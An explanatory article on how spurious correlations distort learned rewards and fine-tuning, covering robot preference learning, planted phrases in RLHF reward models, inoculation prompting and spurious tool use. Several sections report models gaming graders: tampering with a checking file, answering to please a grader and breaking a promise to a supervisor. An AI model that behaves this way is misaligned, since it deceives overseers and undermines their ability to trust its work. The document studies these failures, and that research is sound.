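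|---|---|---|
| Fixed colours and positions | 100% | 23% |
| Varied colours and positions | 100% | 34% |
| Number also varied, usually high | 69% | 48% |
| Number also varied, often high | 49% | 61% |
| One to six cubes, equally often | 17% | 91% |

Varying only the colours and positions made the training data look far more diverse but improved the result by just 11 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from varying the number of cubes, which is what the test changed. A designer who didn't know what the test would change could easily have varied the wrong things. Suau and colleagues got similarly mixed results with random noise. Replacing 20% of the agent's moves with random ones kept PPO reliable in the icy maze, but noise was not enough in the corridor with the key.

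## Learned rewards: robots trained on preferences

People can often tell which of two attempts at a task went better, even when they can't demonstrate the task or write a reward function for it. Preference-based reward learning uses many such comparisons to train a reward model that scores new attempts. In the cheese maze, the comparisons came from GPT-4. An agent then trains by reinforcement learning with the model's scores as its reward. A spurious correlation in the comparisons can therefore distort the reward before the agent's training begins.

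### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model scores each step of a run, and R is the run's total. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two totals into the probability that a person prefers run B to run A:

P(B over A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A totals 1 and B totals 3, the probability that a person chooses B is 20.1 / (2.7 + 20.1), or 88%. Only the difference between the two totals matters, as in Brown and Young's maze study, which used the same formula. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

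Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, draw a causal graph of this process. Causal features of a run determine its true reward. Nuisance features are cues, like the brake light in the driving example. They don't affect the true reward but may correlate with the causal features, because they share a cause or because of how the data was collected. The label on each comparison depends on the true reward and on noise, meaning the person's biases and mistakes. The reward model receives the features and the labels, but not the true reward or the noise. In a second version of the graph, it doesn't receive some of the causal features either.

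### Three robot tasks

Tien and colleagues tested learning rewards from preferences on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

Each task has a known true reward, which a program used to label the comparisons in place of people. The runs came from a skilled agent that made anywhere from none to all of its moves at random, so they ranged from excellent to useless. The largest dataset paired each of 324 runs with every other, for 52,326 comparisons. The researchers tested the reward models on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other runs. They then trained one group of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

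| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policies trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of policies trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

The reward models almost always picked the better of two runs, yet the policies trained on them did far worse than those trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues call this combination reward misidentification. More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326, but in Itch Scratching success rose only from 0 to 1.3%. The large dataset also has less variety than its size suggests, because it reuses the same 324 runs.

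The feeding error shows how a reward can be accurate on the data and wrong elsewhere. Most runs approached the mouth from the front, and few if any went behind the person's head. The reward model relied on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The signed distance is negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. A simplified version in which only distance counts shows the difference.

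| Position of the spoon | Signed distance | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | +20 | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards match everywhere in front of the mouth, so comparisons between runs from the front can't distinguish them. The robot trained on the learned reward moved the spoon towards the head and behind it. It still fed the person in 60.3% of runs, perhaps because the spoon passes the mouth on the way, much as the CoinRun agent hit some coins by accident.

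The reward model relied on a feature that does determine the reward, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but it learned the wrong relationship between the two. Identifying which features are causes would therefore not have prevented the error.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target in the comparisons. But the training runs contained a slight correlation between high reward and fast-moving joints, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the policy spun the arm far faster than anything in the data, and at those speeds even a small weight produced a large reward.

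### Two checks on where the fault lies

A robot may perform badly because its reward is wrong or because training failed to find behaviour that scores well under a good reward. Tien and colleagues used two checks to tell these apart. In the first, they trained policies on the true reward. These policies mostly succeeded, so the training method was capable of learning the tasks.

The second check scores both groups of policies with the learned reward. In all three tasks, the failing policies scored higher: 45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher, 277 against 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 against 10.3 in Itch Scratching. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked as it should, by finding behaviour that scores higher than correct behaviour under the learned reward.

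The second check can also show that the learned reward is not at fault. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot has to run, policies trained on the learned reward succeeded in 33% of runs, compared with 86% for the true reward. With the largest dataset, however, the learned reward was much higher for the good policies (816) than for the bad ones (191). The researchers attribute the low success rate mainly to reinforcement learning and expect that more careful tuning would fix it. They think the reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input.

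### Distractors, noisy labels and hidden food

Tien and colleagues then changed the reward model's input and labels to see what made the problem worse. Eight of the 13 numbers that describe Reacher are distractors, features such as joint angles and speeds that do not affect the true reward. Removing all eight greatly improved the policies, and performance fell almost in proportion to how many remained. In Feeding, removing the distractors did not appear to help, as one would expect if the main error concerns a causal feature.

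To study noisy labels, they simulated four kinds of imperfect user. The first chose between runs with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and so sometimes preferred the slightly worse run. The second gave less weight to the early part of a run, the third skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and the fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The first kind of user mislabelled fewer than 3% of comparisons, but even that did substantial damage.

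In Feeding, the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, on a scale where 0 means the two are equivalent. In the situations covered by the comparisons, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true one than the reward learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that policies reached during their own training, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130), so someone who checked the rewards only on the comparison data would have picked the wrong one. These gaps are small and averaged over three seeds, but they are consistent with the success rates.

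Hiding causal features had the largest effect. In a separate set of Feeding runs, policies succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant information and 4.0% when it had no information about the food. In the latter case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. Policies with the same restricted observations succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward. They could learn to deliver the food without observing it because the true reward depended on whether it arrived, whereas the reward model had no other way to detect this.

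In Itch Scratching, the learned reward failed even when the reward model had all the relevant information, perfect labels, no distractors and a larger network. A good scratch has to land some distance from the previous one without pressing too hard, so it depends on several inputs at once. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network more readily learns a few features that correlate with success throughout a run than a combination that matters only at certain moments.

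Two obvious remedies also failed in preliminary tests. Penalising the policy for leaving the situations in the data made matters worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. The second remedy collected new comparisons from the policy's own runs and updated the reward over 50 rounds. These comparisons should have supplied the missing evidence, for example by comparing a spoon behind the head with one at the mouth, but the policies still performed poorly even though the reward's test accuracy stayed high.

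*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a newer method in which people give a reason for each comparison, such as "avoids collisions". The method represents the reason as a direction in the network's internal space and trains the reward model to score runs mainly along that direction. When the correlations changed, its rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of the comparison methods, and policies in new tasks performed up to twice as well. The method depends on people knowing and stating their real reasons.

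### How this differs from goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, the agent receives the correct reward throughout training but still learns to pursue something else. In reward misidentification, the agent pursues what its reward favours, but the reward is wrong. An agent with a misgeneralized goal behaves well until it encounters new levels, whereas one with a misidentified reward can go wrong during training, because its search for reward leads it into situations that the comparisons never covered.

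CoinRun can illustrate both a wrongly learned reward and goal misgeneralization. If people compare only runs in which the coin is beside the end wall, the reward model may learn to reward reaching the wall. An agent trained with that reward will run past displaced coins and still receive full reward, as it would if a designer had rewarded the wall by mistake. An agent trained with the correct reward, but only with the coin at the end, may also run past displaced coins, but it will receive no reward. Retraining the agents provides two more ways to tell these failures apart.

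| Test | Misidentified reward | Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|---|
| Score the bad behaviour with the reward used in training | High | Low |
| Retrain in the same levels with the true reward | Should fix the behaviour | Changes nothing, since the reward was already correct |
| Retrain with the same reward in distinguishing levels | Should not fix the behaviour | Should fix it if there are enough such levels |

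The tests clearly distinguish a wrong learned reward from goal misgeneralization only if one occurs without the other. If an agent misgeneralizes a reward that was already wrong, its behaviour might score low under both the learned and the true reward.

The second test also needs the true reward, which people usually don't have when they use preference learning. They can still show judges the trained agent's runs next to good runs from another source. If the judges prefer the good runs but the learned reward is higher for the agent's runs, the fault is in the learned reward.

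By the first test, reward misidentification resembles specification gaming, except that nobody wrote down a wrong reward. In Tien and colleagues' main experiments, all the labels were correct, but the reward model generalized wrongly from them. Like the CoinRun agent, the reward model was trained on data that fit two rules equally well.

### Planted phrases in language-model rewards

Developers of language models use the same procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers can plant a cue in the comparisons by adding a phrase to some of the answers.

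*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the answers people chose and 20% of those they rejected. If the additions were independent, the training pairs divide as follows.

| | Rejected answer has the phrase | Rejected answer lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer has the phrase | 16% | 64% |
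| Chosen answer lacks it | 4% | 16% |

Someone who always picked the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right in 80% of these pairs. A reward model trained without the planted phrase was right in 70.6% of test pairs, so the phrase predicts the labels better than anything that model had learned about the answers' content.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why more data of this kind would not help. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, people chose that answer 16 times as often as the other. The best-fitting reward therefore adds a bonus of ln 16, or about 2.8 points, for the phrase. To cancel that bonus, the other answer must be so much better that people would normally prefer it 94% of the time. The 4% of pairs that contradict the cue limit the bonus but don't remove it. In the games, by contrast, the reward was correct on every distinguishing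 level, and a few per cent of such levels was sometimes enough.

For the test, the researchers broke the correlation by adding the phrase to 30% of all answers, whether chosen or rejected. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%. A model that was right 70.6% of the time on content, but always preferred the answer with the phrase when only one had it, would score about 62%. The ordinary model therefore seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely.

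Yang and colleagues' method splits the network's representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the representation is trained to prevent this, so that information about the choices ends up in the first part. This reward model lost only 1.7 points, and nobody had to name the phrase in advance. It is less clear why the method would treat the phrase as irrelevant, since the phrase does help predict people's choices in the training data.

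One result in the same paper resembles Tien and colleagues' main finding. On five sets of maths problems from outside the training data, InfoRM, an existing method, picked the better answer in 82.5% of pairs, almost the same as the ordinary reward model's 83.0%. Language models trained with InfoRM then solved 49.9% of the problems, while those trained with the ordinary reward model solved 83.1%. The starting model had solved 80.0%.

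Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in a similar way. They then sampled 50 of the language model's own answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model. It fell to 62.64% when they penalised the reward model for scoring answers with and without the phrase differently, and to 19.78% when they applied that penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers.

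The drop to 19.78% may be less impressive than it looks, because a single answer without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the phrase, a model that used it in 97% of its answers would score about 20%. The paper also describes the phrase as sycophancy, but the user had suggested the correct answer in every prompt, so agreeing was right. The experiment is useful for measuring how consistently a model uses a stock phrase, but it doesn't measure whether the model endorses a user's mistakes.

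### Removing a cue can strengthen another

Comparisons from real people contain such correlations even when no one plants them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that people in a widely used dataset chose the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer was not. To isolate each feature's effect, they had a language model make answers longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, changing as little else as possible. Reward models trained on that dataset disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the resulting pairs.

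Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer showed more of the unwanted feature. Disagreement fell to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon, but it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had favoured flattery less often than people did and lists about as often, so the extra training overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also found overcorrection in published reward models whose developers had trained them not to favour long answers.

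Suppressing one feature can also shift a language model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a published reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in an answer. They ran four seeds at each penalty strength.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
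| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, and that reward models tend to favour a confident tone. This explains the higher confidence better than the lost accuracy, which could also come from having less room to work out an answer.

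They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of comparisons is enough to establish that a correction worked, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. Their proof keeps the comparisons, reward model and correction the same and changes only the language model that training starts from. Depending on that model, the correction can remove the bias, replace it with another or make the answers worse. They recommend using the corrected reward either to train at least two different language models or to pick the best of several answers from each, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another.

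## Language models: confounded training examples

A designer can build the same kind of coincidence into text. Training examples replace levels, and a feature irrelevant to the intended task predicts the right answer in nearly all of them. Test examples then break that link. Phrases planted in the comparisons used to train reward models create the same kind of coincidence, but they distort the reward itself. In most of the experiments below, the answers or rewards in training are correct, as they were in CoinRun, but are consistent with more than one rule.

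### Ten sums with two unknowns

In an early case from 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten short dialogues. In each one, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks for the value of each letter before it answers. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. The prompt also included a written description of the task, which was to ask for any unknown values and give the result once the computer has them all. Gopher's weights did not change, so it could learn the task only from the prompt.

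Several rules fit the ten examples but differ in how many questions the computer should ask. The researchers then tested expressions with zero, one, two and three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each.

| Possible rule | No unknowns | One | Two (as in the examples) | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
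| Ask for each unknown, but ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's behaviour matched the last rule. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right answer only after the user replied. It could do the sum, so this was not a capability failure.

It is harder to say whether Gopher had a goal. It was trained to continue text, and in all ten dialogues the computer's first line is a question, so another question is a reasonable prediction even though it goes against the instructions at the top. Gopher did keep track of the unknowns, which simple copying would not require, but the test doesn't show that it was trying to obtain information.

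The same team also tested whether a model that had learned to summarise news articles might treat stating facts as a goal, and so invent facts when it summarised an essay that contained none. One of the researchers later recalled that the model sometimes invented facts, but that its behaviour was strange rather than competent, and they left the case out.

When people judge a model's answers, it can be unclear what training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward itself was flawed. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters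 had disagreed with each other.

### Reviews that mention the ambiance

Later experiments plant the cue in the examples used for fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). Each review came with a list of the topics it mentions. For training, they kept reviews that mention ambiance only if they score 3 or 4, and all other reviews only if they score 0, 1 or 2. The test set reverses this pattern.

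The topic list doesn't determine the exact score, so the model still has to read the review to do well in training. One effective shortcut is to use the topic list to choose between the high and low ranges, then use the text to pick a score within that range. On the reversed test, a model using this shortcut picks the wrong range for most reviews and does worse than guessing. This makes reversing a correlation a harsher test than removing it.

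As expected, the model was less accurate on the reversed test after fine-tuning on the confounded reviews than after fine-tuning on reviews without the correlation. This shows that the model relied on a cue, but since it outputs only a number, the result is not evidence of a goal, as with the wolves and huskies.

In another of their training sets, a user proposes solutions to greatest common divisor problems and is always right. The training answers praise the user, confirm the solution and then work through the problem. A model could fit these examples either by checking the user's solution or by agreeing with it regardless. The test uses wrong solutions, and Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, had learned to confirm those too.

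### Planting a second cue as a remedy

The obvious repair is to add examples in which the user is wrong, but someone has to find or write them. Wichers and colleagues leave the answers as they are and change the prompts. Their method, inoculation prompting, has three steps:

1. Describe the unwanted behaviour in an instruction, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."
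2. Add the instruction to every training prompt and fine-tune the model on the original answers.
3. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

The method deliberately adds a second cue, an instruction that accompanies every training example of the unwanted behaviour. The model can then learn to produce the behaviour only when the instruction is present.

Wichers and colleagues sketch why this could work. Suppose one can measure how strongly a model shows some trait, such as agreeing with wrong answers. If training makes the model match its training answers perfectly, the trait changes by roughly this amount in ordinary use:

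change in the trait = k × (trait in the training answers − trait of the untrained model when instructed)

The factor k measures how well a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

As an invented example, suppose the untrained model scores 10 out of 100 for agreeing with wrong answers, the training answers score 90, and k is 0.9. An instruction that raises the model's score to 80 leaves little for training to add, and the model ends at 10 + 0.9 × (90 − 80) = 19. If the instruction raises the score only to 30, the model ends at 64. With no instruction, training would take it to 90.

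This suggests that an instruction can be chosen with little compute by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation between that strength and the accuracy after training was 0.90 in the review task, but only 0.57 in the task about common divisors, where small changes of wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

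The formula also predicts that inoculation can stop a model from learning a trait the developer wants. When the researchers trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and inoculated it against playfulness, it didn't learn empathy either. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the inoculation instruction had already brought out both traits.

In the review task, the best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Even the worst did much better than telling the model only at test time to ignore the categories. Instructions that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, helped much less, so most of the benefit doesn't come from changing the prompt between training and test. The method also worked when food was the cue and the reviews had no topic lists.

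Someone has to know the spurious cue before training, a weakness this method shares with moving the coin in CoinRun. The training instruction must also name the specific unwanted behaviour. When the instruction was to praise the user, the model later praised users less but still agreed with their mistakes.

### When the planted cue comes back

If the model has tied the unwanted behaviour to an instruction, the instruction should bring the behaviour back. This happened in the review task, where the inoculated model relied on the cue more than a model trained without inoculation did when the test prompt included the ambiance instruction.

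*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more serious case. The researchers fine-tuned eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, and the instruction is supposed to prevent that. But the models misbehaved under several other instructions, including a harmless one. A developer who tested them only without instructions could miss the problem.

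Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only with fine-tuning on fixed answers, and later results with reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to write an arithmetic expression but can also tamper with the file that checks it. When the training prompt included an instruction about the loophole, two Qwen models exploited it nearly 100% of the time, and they almost stopped once the researchers removed the instruction. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic experiment in which presenting such cheating as acceptable kept it from spreading into broader misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. The training reward was wrong in both experiments, so they show how well inoculation works but are not examples of goal misgeneralization.

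*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites newer work that found inoculation prompting only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning, and other work that attributes part of the method's effect to training under any fixed prompt. It also reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

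Their own method uses an instruction that no user can type. They add an invented word to the model's vocabulary and train the word's internal representation on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, keeping the rest of the model fixed. During fine-tuning, the word serves as the whole instruction, and the training data also includes clean examples without it. The developer deletes the word before release.

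The researchers tested this on reckless advice about extreme sports, using a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. After inoculation in plain English, typing the English instruction made 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. After inoculation with the invented word, typing that instruction made only 0.1% of them misaligned. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. Attackers with access to the weights could still bring some of it back in two of the three models tested.

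The invented word did not help with the divisor task, where the user is always right in training. The table shows how often each model confirmed a wrong answer without being told to.

| | No inoculation | English instruction | Invented word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 14.9% | 14.7% | 18.1% |

The English instruction helped one model and made almost no difference to the other. The third model, Gemma-4-31B, did not learn to agree with wrong answers at all, although the much smaller Gemma 2B did in a 2025 study. Size may not be the reason, because the two studies differ in more than the model. But the results show that a model may or may not learn the cue from this kind of confounded data.

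### A tag that triggers a search

A maze agent usually starts with random weights, so it has no associations with a corner or a dish. A language model has already learned associations from text in pretraining, and these can make one cue much easier to learn than another. *Spurious Tool Use* provides the clearest evidence of this, from an agent that can search the web or run Python code.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from code. The agent earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each training run, every factual question carried a tag that had no bearing on which tool the question needed. To test the agent, the researchers put the same tag on maths problems and measured how much more often the agent searched.

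| Tag on the factual questions in training | Searches on hard maths, without → with the tag | Searches on school maths, without → with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to mark the final answer | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| A made-up web index number | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| The word "REFERENCE" in brackets | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

The final-answer reward barely discourages such searches, because the agent can ignore what it finds and still answer correctly. With the web index tag, the agent searched on 40.1% of the school maths problems and solved 83.0% of the full set, compared with 84.4% without the tag. Relying on the tag reduces reward so little that these problems barely count as distinguishing levels.

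That may also be why the habit disappeared only once the correlation was quite weak. The researchers varied the share of tagged training examples that called for a search, using the instruction to mark the final answer.

| Tagged examples that called for a search | Extra searches on hard maths (percentage points) | Extra searches on school maths (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
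| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The agent still relied on the cue at 80%, when one in five tagged examples contradicted it. In Cheese in the Corner, about 10% contrary levels was enough to prevent such reliance. The sharp drop between 80% and 70% suggests a threshold, but each row comes from a single training run, so the threshold's exact position could be due to the random seed.

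All three tags suggest looking something up. To test whether that mattered, the researchers also used tags that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, and attached each kind of tag to each type of question. The table gives the largest increase in needless tool use that the tag caused.

| | Tag suggests searching | Tag suggests code |
|---|---|---|
| On factual questions in training | 39.2 points more searches on maths | 3.5 points more searches on maths |
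| On maths problems in training | 2.2 points more Python calls on factual questions | 5.2 points more Python calls on factual questions |

The top row shows the effect of pretraining. The factual questions, the reward and the perfect correlation were the same, but a tag that suggested code hardly made the agent search. Pretraining alone did not produce the behaviour either. Before reinforcement learning, the model searched on at most 0.4% of the maths problems with any of the search tags. Pretraining seems to have created an association that reinforcement learning then strengthened.

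The bottom row shows little effect for either kind of tag. Even the 5.2-point effect is barely above the 4.1 points for an agent trained without tags. "Spurious Tool Use" attributes this to the agent's competence. Over 30 training steps, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the maths problems. On this account, an agent associates a cue with a tool only after it has learned to use the tool well, so better agents may be more prone to such shortcuts.

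The account is plausible, and Langosco and colleagues also treated robust skills as a requirement for goal misgeneralization. But the comparison is confounded, because searching and running code differ in many ways besides how well this agent learned them. With only two tools, any of those differences could explain the result. Training the same agent until its maths improves would be a better test.

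The researchers' remedy was to score each decision to use a tool as well as the final answer. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, is given the question and the tool call and judges whether a competent model would need the tool. Each unnecessary call loses 0.5 points, so a correct answer with two needless searches earns nothing. This reduced searches on maths problems to 0.3% or less, with or without a tag, and did not lower accuracy. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the tag, but someone must decide that needless tool use is the behaviour to look for. The published comparison covers only maths problems, so it doesn't show whether the agent still searched when it should have.

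### The grader as the cue

Reinforcement learning on language models often uses an automated grader to score answers. If the grader is always right in training, doing the task properly and satisfying the grader earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

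A goal of satisfying the grader is harder to detect than a goal tied to a wall or a tag, because the grader's verdict actually produces the reward. More examples with correct verdicts can't separate this goal from the intended one. On an example where the grader is wrong, an agent that aims to satisfy it would still get full reward, so the wrong goal wouldn't show up as a low score the way it did in CoinRun.

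An experimenter could put a false statement about the grader in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. In one such test, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training was asked for a random odd number, while data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But a capable model may recognise the test as a trick and do what it thinks the real evaluator wants. A model whose goal is honesty and one whose goal is a high score might then both behave honestly. This problem doesn't arise when the coin is moved in a maze, because the maze agent can't work out that it is being tested.

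Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way around this, in which the model learns about the grader through fine-tuning instead of reading about it in the prompt. The researchers generate articles, papers and textbook passages that treat a false claim as fact, for example that the grader rewards one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks:

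gap = how often the style appears if the grader rewards it − how often it appears if the leadership prefers it

Suppose the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If reading about a style merely made the model more likely to use it, both copies would use the style equally often and the gap would be zero.

The researchers applied this to several stages of an o3-line training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model must either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to get the work done.

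| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was either more or less honest than the earlier one, depending on what it had read about the grader. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' summary of the study, also compares pairs that leave out the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The gaps within these pairs changed comparatively little during training, so the model had not simply become more obedient to whoever the documents described.

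The results don't show how OpenAI's released models behave, since those also go through safety training. In the discussion of the summary, one of the researchers expects that the method of using false documents may stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the claims don't fit with everything else they have learned. Developers could probably also train current models to detect such claims.

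However, awareness of a grader does not necessarily change behaviour much. A reader in the same discussion quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports that internal signs of such awareness were common in some training environments. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, the models changed mostly in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in bad behaviour.

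The two fine-tuned copies also provide better evidence of a goal than the other language model experiments. An agent that searches whenever it sees a tag needs only a fixed response to that tag. The copies faced the same tasks and differed only in their fine-tuning text about other people's preferences and the grader's. A fixed response to the tasks' wording can't explain why their choices differed to match that text.

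Another way to tell a general goal from a set of habits is to keep some of the habits out of training. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes training a model to write answers that exploit 51 supposed biases of a reward model. The researchers held out five of the biases by removing all training data in which they applied. A model that had learned only separate habits would not be expected to exploit these five, but a model that aimed to get high scores from the reward model would exploit them if it knew about them from earlier training. Models trained on pairs of high-reward and low-reward answers generalized better to the held-out biases than models that only imitated high-reward answers. Two methods that reward the same behaviour can therefore differ in how general a goal they teach.
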